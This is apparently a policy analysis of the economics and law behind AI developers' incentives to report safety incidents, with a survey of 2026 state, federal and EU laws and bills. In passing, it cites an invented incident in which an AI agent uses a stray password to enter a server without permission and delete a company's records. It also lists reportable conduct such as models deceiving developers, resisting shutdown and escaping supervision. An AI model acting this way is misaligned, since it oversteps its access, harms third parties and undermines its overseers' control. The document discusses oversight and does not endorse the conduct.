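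Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied whether liability gives people who might cause harm a reason to find out how dangerous their activity is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his results, which apply to parties that have no insurance and care only about average outcomes. Under strict liability, injurers pay whether or not they were careless, and they learn as much about the risk and take as much care as is best for society. Under negligence, the result varies with the details of the rule, including whether liability depends only on the precautions taken or also on the decision to become informed.

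The strict-liability result makes sense because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes saves the full cost of any harm it prevents. AI developers are unlikely to pay for all the harm they cause, because some victims cannot prove that an AI system was involved and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company is worth. Developers therefore probably already have too little legal incentive to investigate, and immunity would weaken that incentive further unless testing were a condition.

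Insurance can also weaken the incentive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle extend the analysis to risk-averse people who can buy liability insurance. Learning about the danger helps these people choose the right precautions, but they risk finding out that their costs will be high. Insurance protects those who stay uninformed from that risk, so in the model a potential injurer may prefer not to know, even though the information is free. An indemnity that covers a developer regardless of what it has tested could have the same effect.

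*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares firms that must disclose what they learn with firms that may stay silent. In the model, each firm sells a different product and must pay to find out how dangerous that product is. A firm can prove its results to customers, but customers cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad results or no results.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of firms test their products, and each test is equally likely to show an expected harm of $2 or $10 per customer. If disclosure is voluntary, firms with $2 products publish their results and firms with $10 products don't. The silent group then contains the untested firms, whose products average $6 of expected harm, and half as many firms with $10 products. Customers who understand this expect $7.33 of harm from a silent firm, which is too low for a firm with a bad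 result and too high for an untested one.

Both effects encourage testing, because a firm can publish a good result to distinguish itself from silent firms and can hide a bad one. Mandatory disclosure removes both effects. A firm with a bad result has to publish it, so customers can assume that a silent firm has not tested and expect a harm of $6. Firms therefore test less. Polinsky and Shavell find that either system can be better for society, since mandatory disclosure reveals more of the bad news firms have, while voluntary disclosure produces more good news. They could not find a simple condition that determines which is better.

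The model's results are the same under negligence, because firms take the required care and never have to pay. Under strict liability the two systems are equivalent, because customers expect full compensation and so do not care how dangerous the product is. Even a firm with bad news has a reason to warn customers if they can reduce the danger by taking precautions and lose compensation when they don't.

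This model only partly applies to AI. Its firms choose their precautions before they learn about the danger, so testing never helps them fix anything. AI developers test largely to find flaws they can fix, which gives them a reason to keep testing even if they must disclose the results. The model also assumes that customers will punish firms for staying silent. In the invented incident, the plumbing wholesaler was not a customer of the developer, so its losses might not reduce demand for the agent.

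A legislature could require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough. For example, US rules require mattress makers to test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not to test whether the smoke is toxic. An AI rule could likewise require tests only for the dangers legislators had heard of.

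Theorists disagree about whether sellers should be allowed to stay silent. Using a different model, Shavell (1994) concluded in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information and that sellers should have to disclose. He distinguished information that raises a product's value from information that only predicts that value. A test that leads to a repair provides information that raises value.

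A confidential report with a use restriction is a compromise between the two systems. The government learns the bad news, and the developer keeps most of the advantage of staying silent, so it still has a reason to test. But customers learn nothing unless the government warns them.

### How big should the reward for reporting be?

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that wants people to report their own harmful acts. In the basic model, people weigh the gain from a harmful act against the penalty they expect. The authority investigates a random fraction of people, and each investigation is accurate but costs money. Anyone who confesses pays a fixed penalty and avoids investigation.

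Suppose the fine is $50 million and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected fine is $5 million, so the authority can charge a firm that confesses $5 million or slightly less. A firm deciding whether to commit the act still faces essentially the same expected cost, so deterrence does not change. The authority saves the money it would have spent investigating the firms that confess. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

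This argument supports a reduced penalty, but not a complete pardon. If confessing carried no penalty, a firm could commit the act, confess and keep the profit. A use restriction that reduced d to zero would fit the theory well, because the developer would face the same expected liability whether or not it reported. Conditional immunity goes much further, because it removes the liability that deters the harm.

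The right penalty reduction for self-reporting depends on how likely the authority is to discover the act by itself. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot. A large reduction for OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack would have achieved little, because the victim had already called the FBI. If the authority has almost no chance of discovering an incident, as with a near miss in an internal test, almost any penalty for reporting it will deter the developer from doing so.

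The theory is harder to apply where several parties can punish the same act. Kaplow and Shavell assume that one authority controls the whole penalty, but an AI developer may face a federal agency, 50 state attorneys general and private claimants. If silence costs the developer $5 million, and a regulator charges $5 million for a confession that also adds $4 million in expected damages from lawsuits, confessing costs $9 million. To make confessing no more expensive than silence, the regulator would have to cut its penalty to $1 million, or the legislature would have to bar the use of the report in the lawsuits.

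Kaplow and Shavell also explain that some people may stay silent even under a well-designed scheme because they underestimate the penalty, know they are unusually unlikely to be caught, or do not realise what they have done. A lower penalty for self-reporting does not help in the last case, because a company cannot report something it has not noticed. Processing reports also costs money, so a scheme that attracts thousands of trivial bug reports could cost more than it saves.

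### Why would a developer help its rivals?

Even without legal risk, developers may not share with one another, because each can free ride, benefiting from the others' work without contributing.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that spend money to prevent security breaches. When one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other. They deliberately exclude an obvious reason for secrecy by assuming that neither firm profits from a breach at its rival, and their model does not include lawsuits.

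If an outside body could force both firms to share, each firm's total expected cost would be lower. Security could rise or fall, because firms that receive help spend less of their own money on it. But if the firms choose for themselves, the only stable outcome is that neither shares.

In the simplest version of the model, a rival's shared spending substitutes directly for a firm's own. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million by itself and sharing passes on half the value of what a firm spends. If both share, each spends about $6.7 million and is as secure as before. If one firm stops sharing while the other continues, the firm that stopped needs to spend only $5 million, because its rival goes back to spending $10 million and still passes on half the value. Both firms therefore have an incentive to stop sharing, and if both do, each spends $10 million again.

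As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about its rivals' breaches as much as its own. The charges and subsidies would balance on average if everyone cooperated. But the body would have to know how vulnerable each firm is and how much a breach would cost it, so the scheme itself would depend on firms being quite candid.

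This problem carries over to AI most clearly for methods that are expensive to develop, such as a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that receives the test from a rival can save its own researchers the work. A developer loses less by sharing a simple warning, and may gain if the warning prevents an accident that would lead to regulation of the whole industry or public anger at it. The same few companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can stop helping a rival that never reciprocates. Gordon and colleagues' model includes neither the shared benefit of preventing accidents nor repeated dealings, so its prediction of no sharing at all is probably too pessimistic for AI.

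An antitrust exemption would lower d for exchanges between rivals, but it would not stop free riding. A rule that only contributors receive the shared material would be more useful, because it would make part of B depend on sharing.

### Who joins, and do they become less careful?

Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a precaution that cuts its chance of causing a $200 million loss from 3% to 2%. If the developer is liable for the whole loss, the precaution saves it $2 million on average and is worth buying. If the developer is immune or fully indemnified, the precaution saves it nothing, even though society as a whole would still be $1 million better off on average after paying for it.

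Legislators can reduce this moral hazard by protecting only developers who take the precaution. This works only for precautions that the legislature can name and someone can check, whereas liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that only they know about. An indemnity can also leave the developer with part of the loss, such as the $20 million share in the earlier example. That share is too small to motivate the precaution here, because reducing the risk by one percentage point would cut the developer's expected loss by only $200,000.

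A developer's incentive to take care also depends on whether the payer can see how the developer behaves. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, examines insurers that can observe their customers' precautions and insurers that cannot, and finds that insurance changes the incentive to take care. An insurer that sees the precautions can charge careless customers more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that annual renewal lets insurers raise premiums after losses, so some of the incentive remains. A government that gives a free indemnity cannot do this because it charges no premium.

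A use restriction creates much less moral hazard, provided it covers only the report, because the developer still faces the liability it would have faced if it had said nothing. The moral hazard grows if the restriction also covers the underlying logs, because the developer could protect damaging evidence by reporting it.

A use restriction that leaves some legal risk may also attract safer developers first, because their reports contain less that a claimant could use. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, too, firms with good results are the ones that volunteer them. The scheme could then receive mostly reassuring reports while the most worrying developers stay out. As more safe firms join, customers and regulators should become more suspicious of those that stay silent, which puts pressure on them to join. But a silent developer can avoid some of that pressure as long as it can plausibly claim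 that it has not run the test.

Immunity may instead attract the riskiest developers, because they have the most to gain from it. It is worth $20 million to a developer with a 10% chance of a $200 million loss, but only $1 million to one with a 0.5% chance of the same loss. Strict enough conditions could keep the riskiest developers out or make them safer, but they also raise K and may drive away a cautious developer that has little liability to escape.

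### Predictions that evidence could test

The records of aviation, medicine, cybersecurity and pollution control offer evidence on several of these predictions, although none of those industries matches AI exactly.

- If legal risk is the main obstacle, sharing should rise after a protection takes effect, and the increase should come from companies that previously refused. It should be largest for near misses and candid analysis, and small for incidents that outsiders already know about.
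- If K is the main obstacle, use restrictions should have little effect. Companies should respond more to better security, payment for staff time, or a legal duty to report.
- Free riding should produce sharing groups in which many members read reports and few write them. The same companies should report more readily to a government body that gives them something in return.
- Reduced penalties should attract more reports where inspectors have a realistic chance of catching companies that stay silent. If detection is very unlikely, even a generous discount should attract few.
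- A duty to disclose test results without any protection should reduce voluntary testing, especially for dangers that the company cannot easily fix.
- If safer firms join first, members should have had better safety records than non-members before the scheme began. A study that compared the two groups only afterwards would credit the protection with a difference that already existed.
- Immunity and full indemnities should draw in more reluctant companies than use restrictions do. If moral hazard is serious, those companies should also spend less on precautions that the conditions don't require, and have more accidents of the kind those precautions prevent.

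## Which laws and bills protect the information that developers hand over?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. These laws shield the reports from the public better than from regulators and claimants. Members of Congress proposed stronger protection in 2026, but Congress had enacted none of it by the start of December.

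### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The definition also covers catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

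California law would not require the developer to report the wholesaler's deleted records unless the agent in the invented incident had also deceived the developer in that way.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, but the exemption does not limit what officials do with them. The attorney general, who enforces the act, can open a case based on a report. The state can also pass reports to the legislature or the federal government. The act does not keep reports out of lawsuits, so a claimant can demand the developer's copy in discovery.

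New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three require incident reports, and mentions no bar on using those reports in court. The general records laws of New York and Illinois let agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would cause competitive harm. Under those general laws alone, a plain account of what went wrong would be less protected from disclosure than in California, because it may contain no trade secrets.

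The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires their developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, once the rules for those systems take effect. Their providers will normally have 15 days to report to national authorities, or ten if someone has died.

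Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. It does not give that information a blanket exemption from the EU's rules on public access to documents, or stop regulators from acting on what they read. Under Article 73, a national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, which can include pulling the product from the market. A court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence to an injured person with a plausible claim under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026.

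These laws give a developer that fears lawsuits little reason to be candid. Zweifel-Keegan puts the caps on state penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, while sharing added $4 million to the developer's expected legal costs in the earlier worked example. That developer would save money by staying silent and paying the fine, even if the state were certain to catch it. But a jury might treat the developer far more harshly for hiding the incident, and that threat may matter more than the fine.

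### The AI Incident Reporting Act

U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed much stronger protection in June 2026 in a House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would decide which developers and models the bill covers. Those developers would have seven days to report once they knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred.

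The list of reportable events is far wider than California's. It includes cases where a model seeks unauthorised access to a system, deceives its operators or resists shutdown, even if no one is harmed. It also includes some near misses, where only luck or an outsider's actions prevented a serious danger. If the Secretary chose to cover the agent's model, the developer would have to report the wholesaler's incident, because the agent entered a server without permission.

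Behaviour is exempt if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it, the model is not yet in use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The developer might have relied on this exemption when its agent used a stray password in the earlier simulated test. After the agent did the same thing on a real server, the developer could hardly argue that the test gave no indication of how the agent would behave in deployment.

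Each report must describe any known safeguard failure, which comes close to a confession. In exchange, the bill protects the report in several ways.

The public could not obtain it. The bill exempts the information from the Freedom of Information Act and overrides state and local records laws.

Submitting the information would not waive privilege or trade-secret protection, so the developer could attach its lawyers' analysis without the risk that Eichen and colleagues warned about.

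Nobody could use the report as evidence, or demand it in discovery, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. The same would apply to drafts, emails and anything else the developer created solely to prepare the report. This protects only the developer that reported, so the wording would not stop the wholesaler from asking for the report if it sued just the software company that hired the agent.

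No level of government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case against it, with two exceptions. Commerce could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Federal agencies could use a report to respond to a danger to national security or public safety. The second exception is hard to reconcile with the ban, because an order to take a model offline both regulates the developer and averts a danger.

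State attorneys general would not benefit from the public-safety exception, because the bill defines "agency" to cover only federal bodies. Florida, which asked a court in September to restrict ChatGPT, could not have based its case on a report filed under this bill.

Finally, the developer would stay liable for the incident itself if someone could prove that liability with information obtained independently of the report. The bill has no rule on who must prove that the information was independent. When US prosecutors compel a witness to testify under immunity, the Supreme Court requires them to show that their other evidence came from a separate source. A developer would ask for the same rule here, and a state investigating the incident would resist it.

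The information would also be less protected in Congress. Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The use restrictions also apply to other agencies that receive the information, but a legislator could discuss the incident at a public hearing, where the wholesaler's lawyers could learn about it.

Apart from these gaps, the bill comes close to the use restriction that Kaplow and Shavell's theory supports.

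### What the wholesaler would lose

Suppose the developer files its report on the seventh day, and the wholesaler then sues it for $2 million.

| Evidence | Can the wholesaler use it against the developer? |
|---|---|
| The report to Commerce | No |
| Drafts and emails created solely for the report | No |
| The lawyers' analysis attached to the report | No, if it was already privileged |
| The agent's logs | Yes |
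| The month-old test result | Yes |
| An engineer's chat message saying a fix would delay the launch | Yes |
| A memo meant both to fix the fault and to prepare the report | Yes, because the report was not its only purpose |
| An engineer's testimony about what the agent did | Yes |
| The wholesaler's own server records | Yes |

The wholesaler still has most of the evidence it needs to show that the agent deleted its records and that the developer knew of the danger. It loses the developer's explanation of the cause, which would have been the cheapest evidence in the case. Its lawyers would have to reconstruct the cause from the logs, probably with a paid expert. The wholesaler could bear that expense in a $2 million suit, but might have to drop a suit worth $50,000.

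The bar also covers any other use of the report in the case, so the wholesaler's lawyers could not confront a witness with it. The developer could tell Commerce that a missing safeguard caused the deletion and then argue in court that the cause was uncertain. The wholesaler could expose the contradiction only through some other document or witness.

After an incident, engineers write partly to fix the fault and partly to explain it to others. Because of how the memo is treated, a cautious lawyer would tell them to keep it bland and save their frankest analysis for drafts of the report. The government might then get a better account of the failure than the team repairing it.

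### An antitrust exemption for safety work

Moran's bill would not protect a developer for sending its findings to a rival. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered in June, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law.

Companies could exchange information or help one another in good faith to deal with listed AI security risks. The list covers:

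- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of human control over an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these;
- theft, development or use of AI by certain foreign adversaries, where it threatens national security;
- weaknesses that let outsiders copy, steal or sabotage a model, if the consequences are serious enough or an adversary is involved.

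Two developers could probably share information about an agent that uses stolen passwords to escape supervision. The list does not include a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, although many of the suits against OpenAI concern deaths of that kind.

The amendment would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI to reduce a listed risk. They would not need permission, but they would first have to send the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The notice would stay out of public records, and officials could use it only in deciding whether to ask a court to stop the arrangement.

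The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a permitted purpose, though "exclusively" allows an insubstantial amount of other use. A customer or a smaller competitor could still sue, and the companies might have to go through discovery before a court accepted the defence. They would also lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or were otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive. The amendment sets out no procedure for making that determination, so a company's lawyers would be nervous about relying on the exemption.

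Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected proposals for an antitrust exemption at a hearing on 30 September, saying "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk. He complained that executives who warn of existential danger also want permission to collude and a role in writing the rules. He would instead make companies liable for agents they design recklessly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the opposite view in PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, arguing that competitors need a narrow waiver to coordinate on safety measures without being accused of unlawful collusion. PYMNTS also reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have doubts about a waiver and ask whether it would strengthen the largest firms. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration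 used that term for the companies' request, which Koenig describes as a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown of development.

Latta's text addresses Hawley's objection better for exchanges of information than for agreements to delay. It expressly bars using an exchange to fix prices, divide markets or boycott competitors, but these limits don't apply to agreements to delay. If the three leading developers all postponed their next models by six months, each would save the cost of keeping up with the other two, so a court would find it hard to separate the safety reason from the commercial benefit. Amodei's argument is also strongest for delays, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Exchanging test results is already fairly safe under ordinary antitrust law, so the exemption might do little for incident data beyond reassuring lawyers.

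### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create a broader system of federal oversight. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Large developers would also submit summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

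These reports would go through a confidential channel, and only officials who needed to know could see them. The bill does not expressly exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act, but Commerce could probably withhold most of them under that act's existing exemption for confidential commercial information.

The bill's larger gap is that it does not restrict how the reports can be used. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive the same reports, and general state consumer-protection laws would stay in force. An attorney general who was already suing a developer could therefore receive its confidential incident reports and cite them in the next complaint. The bill also does not override state records laws for the copies that states hold, and it has no clause to preserve privilege.

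Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The bill exempts these reports and their supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, but the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each report.

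The bill would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Someone who had lost only property could not sue the verifier, even over deliberate wrongdoing. Anyone suing under the exception would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not begin discovery until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. The bill does not shield the developer, so victims could still sue it.

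This may persuade firms to enter a business in which a single mistake could bankrupt them, but it also removes much of their legal reason to be careful. The main substitute is that they could lose their licence, for example if models they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards against catastrophe.

The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June already included the idea of shielding verifiers, according to Zweifel-Keegan. That draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives document, defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the July bill does. It counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which could have included a user persuading a model to answer requests it had refused. The July bill drops that category and adds two narrower ones, for actual catastrophic harm and for a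 model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. Both versions count loss of control even if no one is injured. The developer in the invented incident might therefore have to report under either version, depending on whether an agent that cleans up the wrong company's server counts as out of control.

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, which drew criticism from labour groups and AI safety advocates. The July bill would override fewer state rules, only those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but with no time limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. If the bill displaced SB 53's reporting duty, developers would lose California's express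 records exemption and receive a less certain federal one.

### Voluntary flaw reports and Anthropic's draft

The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a bill that would set up a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support common definitions and a national database of AI flaws. The summary mentions no confidentiality rule, use restriction or immunity. NIST already runs a national database of ordinary software vulnerabilities, as the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross notes in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*. A shared database works well for flaws that other companies can fix, but less well for a developer's own near misses, because the developer could decline to submit them.

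Anthropic has taken its own draft AI safety bill to Congress, as Politico first reported on 16 October. The draft would require developers to test their most capable models, disclose their findings and pay for independent evaluations, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The draft would also override some state laws.

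CNA's account mentions no confidentiality rule, no use restriction and no legal protection for evaluators, but a short news story could easily omit them. The 72-hour referral in Anthropic's draft would send the most alarming results straight to officials who could seek a shutdown, whereas Moran would let federal agencies act on a danger but otherwise separate reporting from enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

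### Where the bills stand after the elections

The table compares how each measure protects the information a developer hands over. For Latta's amendment, that information is the notice of a coordinated delay.

| Law or bill | Kept from the public? | Can regulators use it against the developer? | Can claimants use it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
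| New York RAISE Act | Trade secrets, at least | Yes | Yes | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Trade secrets, at least | No known bar | No known bar | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Confidential business information | Yes | Yes, by court order | Article 55 in force; Article 73 to follow |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Yes | Only to avert danger or enforce the reporting duty | No | Introduced |
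| Latta amendment | Yes | Only to seek an injunction | No clear bar | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers' full reports, yes; incident reports, probably | Yes | Yes | In committee |
| H.R. 9333 | No rule in the committee summary | No known bar | No known bar | Passed by committee |
| Anthropic's draft | No rule reported | Yes, to seek a suspension | No known bar | Not introduced |

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November and will take over in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that the current Congress leaves unfinished will lapse when it ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

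Latta's amendment might have passed more quickly as part of the annual defence bill, and its numbering suggests that he meant it for Title XVII of that bill. The House-passed version would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which otherwise expires on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Companies were still asking for an antitrust exemption in October, and opposition from Hawley and the administration makes a late addition to the bill unlikely.

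The FRONTIER Act has the most visible support, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues report that her version would require more incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. They mention no new protection for the reports. If she adds none, developers would have to report more without gaining protection, and California's attorney general might receive reports of the same incident under both state and federal law.

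Moran will be in the minority from January, but he will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that already has more than two dozen House members from both parties. He could use the caucus to press for his use restriction as part of a larger bill. Any such bill would need some Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required in the Senate. It would then need the signature of President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation.

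Democrats can investigate AI developers without any of these measures. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects the party and its allies want to examine. From January, committee chairs can subpoena a developer's incident records and read them out at a hearing. The exemption from California's public records law in SB 53 would not stop them.

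## Which laws and bills offer immunity for harm in return for testing or disclosure?

Under Moran's bill, a developer that reports an incident can still lose a lawsuit over it. Other bills would free developers from liability for the harm itself if they have their models certified or publish enough information about them. California passed one of these bills in September 2026, but only after legislators had removed the immunity. An Illinois bill never left committee, and Congress has not acted on a federal bill.

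### How California's SB 813 lost its immunity

In March 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed that private bodies approved by the attorney general should certify AI models and applications. A developer would have to show "heightened care" and tell its certifier about its incidents, the risks it had detected and its efforts to reduce them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In return, certification would be an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

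The defence also covered businesses that used a certified model. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. In that example, the pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome this, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This left developers with very little protection, because a claimant alleging negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and reasonable care is not a defence to strict product liability.

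The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the bill's nonprofit sponsor, Fathom, said a new version would change the type of legal protection. By January 2026, the bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no protection. In July, an Assembly committee added one sentence about lawsuits, which remained in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. Under that sentence, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

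Neither the presumption nor any immunity survived. The Consumer Attorneys of California had told the Judiciary Committee that courts already let a company argue that it met its duty of care by following good standards, so the remaining sentence probably changes little. An audit report warning of a fault could also help the claimant, because the law does not exempt audit reports from discovery.

The signed law also requires less disclosure than the 2025 version, under which certifiers would have reported to the legislature each year on the risks they observed, the repairs they ordered and whether developers made them. Under the signed law, the approved auditors, now called independent verification organisations, report on their own methods, funding and governance. Developers don't have to hire one, and the state has until 2028 to set the criteria for approving them. The law may eventually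 produce better auditors, but it gives secretive developers hardly any legal incentive to grant them access.

### The same idea in Ohio and Connecticut

Ohio's HB 628 kept the protection that California dropped. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) describes a presumption against liability for injury or property damage if a licensed organisation had verified the model against the risk that caused the harm. To overcome it, the claimant would need clear and convincing evidence that a listed type of misconduct by the defendant caused the injury. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, ignoring its instructions and failing to tell it about newly identified risks, but not ordinary carelessness.

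In the hypothetical accident, a developer would probably defeat the wholesaler's claim if it had told its verifier about the stray-password test and made any repairs the verifier ordered. A developer that hid the test could lose its protection. No other scheme described here rewards disclosure so directly, although the developer owes that disclosure to the verifier. The public would see a list of verified models, combined results and anonymised descriptions of some risks. The wholesaler would need discovery to learn what the developer had told its verifier.

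The bill had hearings in March 2026, with Fathom testifying in favour, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026).

Connecticut's legislature passed a weaker version in 2026, a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. According to BABL AI, an auditing firm, a company can use its verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage, but not in state enforcement cases. Fathom calls this "a meaningful market incentive", which seems overstated, since a company could often introduce such evidence without the law. A University of Connecticut institute's planned evaluation of the pilot may provide some direct evidence of whether such a small legal advantage attracts companies. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea, as Fathom (2026) reported in April.

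### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025. The bill would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for their products' errors when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use those products to serve clients. The immunity is not limited to claims by clients, so a bystander hurt by such an error could not sue the developer either. The client or bystander could still sue the professional.

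To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product, and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, the evaluations, the product's limits and the safeguards. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failure modes.

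The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, fraud, or knowing misrepresentation. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the product fails. If it missed the deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm.

The RISE Act would give developers immunity in return for some information that outsiders do not reliably get. The largest developers already publish model cards, but a company selling diagnostic software to hospitals may publish much less, and the bill would cover both. Its limits on redaction and its 30-day rule are also stricter than anything a developer faces when it publishes voluntarily.

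The bill requires no outside testing, however. The model card has to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so light testing is enough if the whole industry tests lightly. The duty to update covers only failures that the developer has discovered, which gives it a reason not to search thoroughly for failures. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

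### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois bill SB 3444, introduced in February 2026 by state senator Bill Cunningham, covered only disasters. OpenAI backed it, and critics considered it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or over $100 million of computing. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention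 in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

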